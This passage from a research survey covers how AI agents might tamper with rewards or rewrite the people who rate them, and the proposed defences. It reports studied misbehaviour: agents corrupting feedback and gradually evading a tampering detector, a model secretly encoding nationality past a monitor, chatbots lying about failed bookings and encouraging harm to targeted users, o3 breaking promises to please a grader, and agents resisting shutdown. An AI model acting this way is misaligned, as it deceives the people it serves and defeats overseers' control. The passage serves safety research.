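In the chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. One candidate utility function gives 0 for the neutral position and −1 for losing, while the other gives 0 for the neutral position and 1 for losing. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the first, which is correct.

Without the restriction, the best plan is to lose and fix the reward sensor at 1. Only the second function gives 1 for losing, so the agent would become certain that losing was the goal, and it expects the plan to score 1. The restriction rules this out, because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 under this plan, while its beliefs about the utility functions give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Losing with an unaltered sensor has an expected score of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent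 prefers the neutral position.

The flagger's button fails the same check. After a press the flagger is certain that people will approve its next decision, whereas its beliefs about their standards give approval a probability of 0.9. Everitt and Hutter prove that, for permitted actions, the value of an action *a* reduces to

Σ_s Σ_u B(*s* | *a*) × C(*u*) × *u*(*s*)

The reward no longer appears in the agent's calculation, so the agent can't gain by corrupting it. A small simulation used 20 states, 10 candidate utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. In some states the sensor was honest, and in others it reversed the reward or showed a constant −3 or 3. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor showed 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could enter only states with an honest sensor.

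The designer doesn't have to list the ways an agent might tamper, but does have to give the utility functions initial probabilities that match the agent's reward predictions wherever nobody has tampered. In the simulation, two well-chosen honest states were enough to work out these probabilities. Everitt and Hutter say that how to do this robustly remains an open question.

The restriction also has gaps. In the neutral position both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so the agent may fix its sensor at 0, although it gains nothing by doing so. The restriction can also allow a button that tosses a coin, if the coin gives each answer the probability the agent already assigned to it. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it doesn't apply to the cake-or-death agent, which gained 1.5 by acting on the coin's answer afterwards.

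The strict rule may forbid every action if a stranger might press the button no matter what the agent does. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action is permitted, and they ask whether the rule could be relaxed so that it only has to hold on average.

### Rating one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned a related idea into a training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training uses the rating only to adjust how often the agent chooses the rated action.

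Suppose the agent can work or press a button. Honest people rate working 1 and pressing 0, but a press adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so the agent learns to press. In decoupled training, if the agent presses half the time, the extra 10 is added equally often to ratings of either action, which raises both averages by 5. Working averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so working still rates 1 higher, as it does in the honest ratings.

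The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. A button that makes people give everything the maximum rating breaks this assumption, but in the example it only shrinks the difference between working and pressing. If the button instead makes people admire pressing itself, the method can fail. Suppose rewritten people rate pressing 10 and still rate working 1. An agent that presses more than 10 per cent of the time gets a higher average rating for pressing than for working, so it learns to press more often.

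Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, where an agent moved through a three-dimensional room and collected apples. The distance between two blocks in the room encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
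| Ratings of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from short-sighted training on ratings, which all the approval methods used. An agent trained on ratings of its own actions tampered when it came across a block on its way to the apples, but it didn't go looking for one. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling lowered the rate from 26 to 12 per cent.

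The supervisor was unusually good because it was a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of each action before anyone rewrote that supervisor.

### Foresight from an overseer

MONA also removes future scores from the agent's calculation. It rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of its later usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control them all.

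The flagger's calculation leaves out the 200 points that a press brings later and counts only the overseer's opinion of the press. If the overseer understands what the button does and deducts 50 points, the agent won't press it even to save 49 points. If the overseer sees only a harmless-looking step and deducts nothing, the agent is indifferent between pressing and not pressing.

Besides the coding task, Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on simulated loan applications. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, and a monitor checked the language model's notes for references to it. Ordinary training taught the model to secretly encode the nationality in its notes, while MONA did not. In a grid world, an agent with ordinary training learned to block a camera so that it could score twice for a task it should have done once, which MONA also prevented.

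The method works only if the overseer doesn't base approval on the outcomes of the agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step tampering could return when approval did depend on outcomes. If the overseer waited to see how satisfied people were after a button press, the approval would reflect the satisfaction of people the button had rewritten.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

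### The Corrigibility Transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tries to avoid that loss of performance by converting an existing goal into a corrigible one. An AI is corrigible, roughly, if its goal gives it no reason to avoid shutdown or a change of goal when people request one through the proper channel. The method first lets the agent reject such requests without losing anything, so that giving anything up to prevent them is wasteful. It then rewards each action immediately with the score the agent predicts it would get under the original goal *if it rejected the requests*, whether or not it actually rejects them. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting them.

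Suppose a task is worth 10, disabling the off switch costs 1, the bonus is 0.5, and people will order the AI to stop.

| What the AI does | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the task and ignores the order | 10 | 10 |
| Disables the switch, set to ignore orders | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the switch, set to obey orders | 9 | 9.5 |
| Starts the task and obeys the order | 0 | 10.5 |

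The transformed goal favours the same task as the original, but with the agent obeying the order rather than ignoring it. Hudson also describes a fault in compensation schemes like Armstrong's. Because the agent's expected score sets its compensation, it may deceive itself into expecting a high score before a shutdown. The transformation avoids this by giving the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it acts, when deceiving itself can no longer help.

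Hudson trained small neural networks to cross a grid containing two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of sending a shutdown signal. Only one tile's signal was legitimate, and the agent could press a button to disable either tile. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted legitimate shutdown in 89.06 per cent of tests with both tiles active and 92.19 per cent with only the legitimate one active. Four comparison agents accepted it in less than 10 per cent of tests. Hudson had first trained all the agents on routes where they rejected shutdown, which may have made the comparison agents more resistant to it.

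One comparison agent could not reject the signal. When only the legitimate tile was active, it disabled that tile in almost 80 per cent of tests. Forcing an agent to obey an order can therefore give it a reason to prevent the order from being given.

In a second experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit could trigger a change of goal. Where fruit was plentiful, the agent with the transformed goal accepted the change 97.67 per cent of the time, compared with 5.13 per cent for a standard agent. An agent given a large reward for accepting did so 96.41 per cent of the time, but did worse where fruit was scarcer. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, also reports corrigible behaviour in language models given the transformed goal in their prompts.

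How the transformation affects the magic-button test depends on why the AI wants to press the button. The paperclip maximiser would give up 400 paperclips to press it because people might otherwise close its factory. If they would close it with a legitimate shutdown signal, the AI could reject the signal without losing any paperclips, so after the transformation it would give up none to press the button. It would still give up 400 if they would cut off the electricity instead. An AI whose original goal is people's approval would also gain by rewriting them, because the transformation preserves whatever ordinary actions the original goal favours.

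### Why zero is not protection

An agent that would give up no points to press the button is no safer than the greedy agent, because it would give up no points to avoid pressing it either. If the button lies on the shortest route to the flagger's next image, and pressing it saves 0.01 points, the flagger presses it. Its calculation is correct but leaves out the effect on the people whose brains it rewrites.

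Armstrong acknowledges the same weakness in his work on off switches. An indifferent AI has no reason to protect the switch and may dismantle it for raw materials. He concludes that designers must combine indifference with "more active measures". His agent with changing goals would also sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. Suppose its next goal would yield 1,000 points with honest teachers and none if it presses the button. The compensation cancels both figures, so the agent would press the button for a gain of 0.01 under its present goal.

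Uesato and colleagues similarly concede that decoupled agents may still corrupt their feedback. They expect only that the agents won't try to. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work.

In practice, indifference may protect people better than the test suggests. Everitt and Hutter expect an agent without a motive to tamper with its reward to leave it alone, because deliberate tampering normally takes effort that the agent could spend on something else. Rewriting a brain without the magic button would presumably take a great deal of effort. Indifference offers less protection in ordinary conversation, because a sentence that shifts a user's opinion may be no harder to write than one that doesn't. An indifferent assistant could choose the manipulative sentence just because it was slightly shorter.

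Removing the influence completely is also hard. If Steiner's special model accidentally included 1 per cent of the button's effect on people's verdicts, the flagger would again give up as much as 2 points to press the button.

### Adding a penalty for influence

A penalty can make the willingness to pay negative. Its size depends on what the agent would otherwise gain. If people detect a press with probability *q* and then deduct *P* points, the agent refrains only when

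*q* × *P* > the gain from pressing

A penalty of 250 points with a 70 per cent chance of detection subtracts 175 points on average, which is too little to deter the original flagger from gaining 200. A penalty of 1 point is more than enough to deter an indifferent flagger that would gain 0.01.

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled examples of behaviour with and without it, and penalised agents when the network detected tampering. The detector caught all the tampering by a separate standard agent. But when they trained a new agent with this penalty, it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of episodes it did so without setting off the detector. The penalty worked better on an agent that learned from incorruptible feedback and so had no motive to tamper, reducing its tampering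 rate from 6 to 2 per cent. This suggests that designers should remove the motive first and use the penalty to reduce accidental tampering.

Hudson considers penalising a known list of actions, namely those that create other AIs that resist correction. The designer has to specify the list and set the penalty higher than the most the agent could gain from any listed action. A large penalty is also risky, because the agent will accept a loss of up to that amount to find an unlisted action with the same effect. Steiner similarly objects that designers of self-modifying agents shouldn't have to think of every possible modification and penalise it.

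An overseer's disapproval, as in MONA, doesn't require a list or labelled examples, but the overseer has to recognise harmful influence before it happens. All these penalties also require someone to decide which influence is harmful. A penalty on every change in people's wishes would punish the sandwich drone for telling a customer that the kitchen had run out of cheese, since the customer might then order something else.

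## Models trained on human feedback

In the designs discussed so far, the agent is built to maximise a score that someone wrote down. Chatbot developers don't write such a score into the model. They adjust the model until people rate its answers highly, and what it ends up pursuing is an open question. Talking to some of the people who rate it gives the model a weak substitute for a button that rewrites brains.

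A model can get a better rating in three ways without doing better work. Suppose customers rate the sandwich drone after each delivery. The drone can flatter a customer who always rewards flattery, which exploits an existing weakness. It can report a delivery that never happened and collect the rating before the customer looks outside, which is deception. Or it can talk customers into wanting whichever sandwich is easiest to bring. Only the last changes what the customer wants, as the magic button does. Most of the experimental evidence concerns flattery and deception.

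### Training methods that bring out the incentive

Some of the earliest experiments used learners far simpler than a chatbot. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise a learner's score. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner does it. The magic-button test can show only that an incentive is present.

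In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, and is penalised by the square of each error. Predicting zero for both minimises the expected penalty at any single step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected penalty. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, that prediction also lowers the next expected penalty by 1, so the learner gains about 0.75 by changing what it has to predict.

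In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The designers made the agent count only its present reward, so it should never cooperate. Steiner's greedy flagger is protected from the button in the same way, since it ignores the scores of later networks.

Learners with ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed, although no single learner had started to plan ahead. A learner that happened to cooperate had usually cooperated on the previous move too, so it had a higher reward when the method compared learners, and the method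 copied it.

Q-learning failed in three of five runs without any such selection. In those runs it cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although it too counted only the present reward. An agent that mostly repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, so cooperating seems to produce the reward that the previous move earned. So a learner with a one-step horizon won't necessarily behave like the greedy flagger.

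Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the ordinary level, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in small populations with very frequent comparisons.

Their third experiment is the most similar to the magic-button test because its simulated users change. A news service predicts which type of article a user will click on. Each time it puts a topic at the top of the page, that type of user becomes more interested in the topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the service accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent showed this extra change, and moving them between environments didn't prevent it.

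Selecting for accuracy made interests change more, although nobody had rewarded the recommender for influencing anyone. The change alone proves nothing, because the researchers wrote that effect into the simulation.

### Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in four settings, using ratings from users played by other language models. In each round they collected conversations with the latest version, then trained it towards its best-rated replies and away from its worst-rated ones. The chatbot had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in almost every setting, but within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour in all four.

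| Setting | What raised the rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| Ticket booking | No mention of a failed booking | Claim success, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | The user's enjoyment after taking the action | Leave out the risks |

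In the first two settings, the chatbot exploits users' existing liking for support and agreement. In the third, it deceives users, who can't see that the booking tool has failed. The fourth is closer to the magic button, because the chatbot changes what users decide to do, and their experience of doing it raises the ratings they give later. But the simulation specified in advance that users would enjoy the risky action, so the chatbot didn't have to give them new tastes.

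Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", because they think "tampering" fits deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as a change in someone's preferences or values. They concede that either term would fit the mathematics.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background notes about them, encouraged their bad habits, and treated the other 98 per cent properly. Such a model can look safe on average. This one scored no differently from the original chatbot on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language.

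Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about the booking but learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

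The same problems appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, still small by current standards. All the users were simulated, though the researchers cite a study by Wen and others in which models trained on annotators' feedback learned to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two steps. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model would learn to change someone's preferences slowly and benefit from the change later.

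A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

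Users' approval also helped the update get through review. A small group tried it before launch and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the favourable signals from users. This resembles population-based training, with the company as the outer loop. A developer that keeps whichever version people like best can select for flattery even if the training reward doesn't.

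The episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI made several changes in the same update and doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also exploited a weakness that some users already had, a preference for agreeable answers, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it changed what they wanted.

### Higher scores with no change in the rater

A model can also bias its own training data while every rater judges honestly. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that people compare responses the model wrote. If its best responses also promote a certain brand, people will choose them for their quality. The data record which response people preferred but not why, so a reward model may learn to favour the brand as well as the quality. Further training then strengthens the bias. The update channel has gone wrong here even though the model hasn't deceived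 the raters about the quality of its work or changed their tastes.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed the human rater altogether and let the model grade itself. They first work out what this is worth. Suppose the model can always award itself the maximum grade of 1, and honest work would earn it at most *r* on average. If it does one step of honest work and then goes back to the best policy, it loses the difference on that step and nothing afterwards. The gain from inflating the grade instead is therefore at least

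1 − *r*

If honest work earns 0.2, inflating a single grade gains at least 0.8.

Researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories. In one condition, the model graded its own work and received that grade as its reward. In a second, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure of quality set the reward. In a third, the outside measure set the reward and the model did not grade itself.

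Summary quality was measured by overlap with a reference text. When Llama's own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while quality stayed near 0.05. With outside rewards and no self-grading, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. Control of the reward therefore explains about 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest looks like ordinary overconfidence. This comparison works like the control that cuts the flagger's update channel, because the model still grades itself but its grades no longer affect the reward.

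Inflation was smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong, at about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral also kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while it inflated its grades, so a model can exploit the measure and still do the task. But this is an unusually easy form of wireheading, because the model only has to learn to write a high number, which it could do without any concept of reward.

### How far a model can change someone's mind

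An AI has to be persuasive to change what its raters want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. These debaters raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters didn't close this gap, but restricting the models to human message length and writing speed did.

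The models seem to have won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when the researchers slowed them down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense of being lied to. Raters can't mark down a falsehood they don't detect, so this result is relevant to deception as well as to changing minds.

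The effect extended to donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

Most of the change didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

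How much this fading matters depends on when the ratings arrive. A rater whose mind changes for ten minutes can still submit the altered rating in that time. But if the change wore off after 100 of the flagger's 1,000 images, the flagger would gain only 20 points from the button instead of 200.

These experiments measure how well models can persuade when researchers tell them to. They measure opinions on policy and gifts to charity, which are different from what someone wants from an AI. Some of the persuasion may have been legitimate, because people can learn from an argument. But people who talked to the fundraising AI rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable than the canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that ratings of this kind may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. If so, a model trained on such ratings could get more reward by persuading people, even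 if its developers never asked it to.

### Does reward become the goal?

The value of the button depends on what the agent wants. The flagger's figure of 200 points is based on the assumption that the agent wants approval, which is true by definition in Steiner's design. A tester who assumes the same of a trained model is inferring the model's motive from its training objective.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejected that inference in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, so it shapes a model's habits but need not become its goal. Suppose people reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens its routines for spotting, picking up and carrying rubbish. If the robot later discovers the button that delivers the reward, it may foresee that pressing the button would train it to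 press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. That would be a bad outcome by its present goal, so it leaves the button alone.

On this view, two flaggers with identical training could get opposite results. One might learn to want approval and give something up to have people rewritten, while the other might learn to want correct flagging and, like the observation-utility flagger, give something up to prevent the rewriting. As long as honest people judge every image correctly, the two behave alike and can't be told apart in training.

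Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, accepts that training an agent with reward doesn't by definition make it seek reward. He worries that feedback can never count against a model that tracks the feedback process itself, a problem that also arose with the labelled examples of bridge-building. If people misjudge 30 images in 1,000, a flagger that always gives the right answer earns 970 approvals, while one that gives the answers it predicts people will give, including their mistakes, earns 1,000. Training can't favour the first flagger, and it favours the second wherever people make mistakes.

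Turner replied that the timing of rewards matters as well as their content. An agent's values might form before it knows anything about its training. Once it understood that training, it could protect those values, for example by setting its own learning rate to zero. Demski thought, with low confidence, that the order of the evidence makes little difference in deep networks. He thought this was more likely to hold for language models than for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

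They also disagree about how a designer should proceed. Turner is confident that skilful training on human feedback can instil good values directly. Demski wants designers to specify first what they are trying to teach, because they may otherwise overlook a class of failures. For example, a designer might give an agent chances to tamper with its reward circuitry and penalise it whenever it did. The agent could learn to leave the circuitry alone but still manipulate the people teaching it, which is the failure the magic button is meant to test for.

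Turner has since dropped one of his arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that a system couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model edited its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though researchers had nudged it step by step towards doing so. He also says that a model that hard-codes the answers to a programming test has found an unintended solution, which doesn't show that it wants the reward signal.

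In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI that works like a brain might behave, described another possibility. If people reward such an AI by pressing a button it can see, the AI would come to want the press itself after a few repetitions, because the press comes just before every reward. Byrnes distinguishes this from wanting reward, just as a hungry person wants food rather than the signal eating sets off in the brain, and he doesn't count the AI's desire as wireheading.

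An AI that wants people to press a button could still fail the magic-button test, because it would gain from rewriting them so that they pressed it all day. Byrnes suggests that such an AI might brainwash or drug people if it became powerful enough, which is one reason he calls the scheme a terrible plan. So even if Turner is right that reward doesn't become the AI's goal, the raters are safe only if their approval doesn't become its goal either.

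### Evidence that would separate these views

Models whose goals are task completion, approval or reward may all behave alike in ordinary work. They should behave differently if they could change their raters or directly change the stored reward. The table assumes that neither change helps with the task and that the model can predict the results of each.

| What the model wants | Gain from rewriting people to approve | Gain from overwriting the reward, with people unchanged |
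|---|---|---|
| The finished task | No | No |
| People's approval | Yes | No |
| The reward itself | Yes, if their approval sets it | Yes |

Turner has said he would be proved wrong if a model trained with standard reinforcement learning, when forced to choose between finishing a task and getting more reward, chose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings. The model would also have to interfere with the reward signal or deceive whoever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task wouldn't count.

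*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on a different set of invented documents about what its grader (the automated process that scores its work) rewards. One set says the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other swaps the two preferences. Both copies then get a task they can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Any difference in their behavior must come from their beliefs about the grader and the leadership.

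They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In coding tests, the documents described harmless style preferences, such as which kind of loop the grader liked. During the run, the model again became more likely to side with the grader over users or developers. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so it hadn't just become more responsive to everyone's preferences. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version of it trained to cheat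 on tests shifted by 86.

The late version of o3 seems to act on a belief about what its grader rewards, and more training strengthened the belief's effect on its behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning leaves a model with only task-specific habits. But in the promise test the model chooses how to work and has no opportunity to change the grader, so the test doesn't meet Turner's conditions. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal. They note that the behaviour can depend on the setting, so a model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

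One could extend their method to the magic button. One copy of a model would read that ratings from manipulated people count in its training, and another would read that developers discard them. Each copy could then change its simulated raters, but doing so would slightly reduce its performance on the task. If only the first copy changes them, its motive depends on the update channel, that is, on how the ratings affect its training. If both do, they may want approval for its own sake, as Byrnes's AI does, or something else that compliant people can provide. If neither does, the model may care about the task or the people, or it may have failed to work out what it could gain.

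### Asking a chat model whether it would press

A quicker experiment is to describe the button to a chat model and ask whether it would press it. This measures the model's answer, which training has shaped. Most raters would presumably prefer a chatbot that declines to rewrite human brains, so the answer will be no whether the model cares about people or only about ratings.

For the second model, saying no would be consistent with pressing the button. If the flagger could talk, it might earn 1 point of approval by promising not to press and then gain 200 by pressing. The test compares the results of pressing and not pressing, and promising is a separate action with its own reward.

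Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognising this kind of question as a test. In one, the model sides with users because it expects graders to reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and writes the code the user would like. The researchers selected these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens. The risk that a model will recognise the test is one reason the researchers change its beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the question.

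Reading a model's reasoning may not settle the matter either. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but chose the action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Williams and colleagues found that their chatbot nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even though they hadn't trained it on its reasoning. When they asked it to defend a harmful reply, it argued that the reply was harmless.

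A model's confession is no more reliable. When confronted about treating gullible users differently, the chatbot sometimes refused to continue and sometimes admitted to tailoring its answers. Turner points out that when a model writes about getting a higher reward, the phrase may only mean doing well, or the model may be repeating text about AI from its training data. A chat model's statement that it would press the button could have the same explanations.

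## When people's values may rightly change

Under the magic-button test, an AI's design is faulty if the AI would gain anything by rewriting people. This is harder to accept when someone has asked to be changed than when the button makes people give a 9 to something they would have rated a 4.

Suppose a clear-headed addict asks to lose his craving, and his AI maximises the share of his wants that it meets. It now meets 70 per cent of them, and the rest is the craving, which it won't feed. A button that erased the craving would raise the share to 100 per cent, a gain of 30 percentage points. Such an AI would gain just as much from the drug in *Embedded Agency* that made people want only the drug, so the test can't distinguish curing one addict from making everyone addicted.

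Two other cases raise different doubts. In the first, a pupil finds music dull but suspects she is missing something and wants to be taught to love it. In the second, a listener is drifting from pop towards folk and will probably prefer folk by next year, whatever his AI does. The table shows how each result rates by the person's earlier values, later values and considered values, which are the ones they would hold after calm, well-informed reflection.

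| Person | What the button writes | Who asked | By earlier values | By later values | By considered values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addict | The end of the craving | He did, in a calm hour | Divided: he wants the drug and wants to stop wanting it | Good | Probably good |
| Pupil | A love of music | She did, but she asked for lessons | Of little value yet | Good | Good, unless the lessons mattered to her |
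| Listener | A preference for folk | Nobody | Worse than his present taste | Good | Unclear |

Later values approve in every row, but the button wrote them.

### A model in which preferences move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse such cases formally. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step for reward. The standard version has one fixed reward function. Theirs adds θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate them. The expression

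T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

is the probability that action *a* moves the world from state *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′. The AI can therefore change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, which also rates actions that the AI takes while the person is in some other state, much as a sober man can have views about how his friends should treat him when he is drunk.

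In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired.

| Diana's state | Her rating of doing nothing | Her rating of a nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tired | 10 | −100 |
| Energised | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the trainer compares nudging her every day for ten days with never nudging her. The result depends on which Diana does the rating.

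| Whose ratings count | Ten nudges | No nudges | Gain from nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana's on each day | 800 | 100 | +700 |
| Diana's on the last day, applied to all ten | 1,000 | 100 | +900 |
| Tired Diana's throughout | −1,000 | 100 | −1,100 |
| Energised Diana's throughout | 1,000 | −1,000 | +2,000 |

In the first row, Diana is tired when she rates the first nudge −100 and energised when she rates each of the other nine 100. Over two days, nudging her would total 0 and leaving her alone would total 20, so a trainer that counts ratings this way nudges only if it plans at least three days ahead.

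The trainer fails the magic-button test in three of the four rows, yet many people would want it to nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues say one could argue that energised Diana better represents her "higher self", but they acknowledge that nudging her may be paternalistic.

The next example changes the story but keeps every number. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more of them, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. Bob's two states rate these options exactly as Diana's rate hers. A rule that uses only the numbers, such as the magic-button test, therefore can't support nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone.

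A critic could reply that Bob's ratings must be wrong. If he dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would rate the first step far below −100, low enough to outweigh everything after it. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and the two would keep adjusting their ratings forever. Adding up the ratings also assumes that Bob's two selves use the same scale.

Carroll and colleagues show what can go wrong with that assumption. In another example, a person at first rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Influence brings about a second state, in which the person rates them 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction in both states. But an AI that adds up the person's ratings at each of ten steps can get 185 with influence and only 50 without it, because the person rates everything higher in the second state. The test's verdict seems right here, since the AI gains by doing something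 the person doesn't want in either state.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the AI. They differ mainly in whose ratings count.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards it even when the AI plans a single step |
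| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early views and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Those of the selves the person would have become without the AI | Can still reward influence, and gives up on improving those selves |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
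| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Rewards clickbait that costs the user's trust later |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self that the designer selects | The designer may select badly, and influence can still pay |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Six of the eight can reward unwanted influence. The two exceptions, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, often leave the AI with nothing to do.

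A general proof for real-time reward covers a person with two possible states and a one-way change between them, which describes a magic button well. If the person's long-run average rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the AI will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead.

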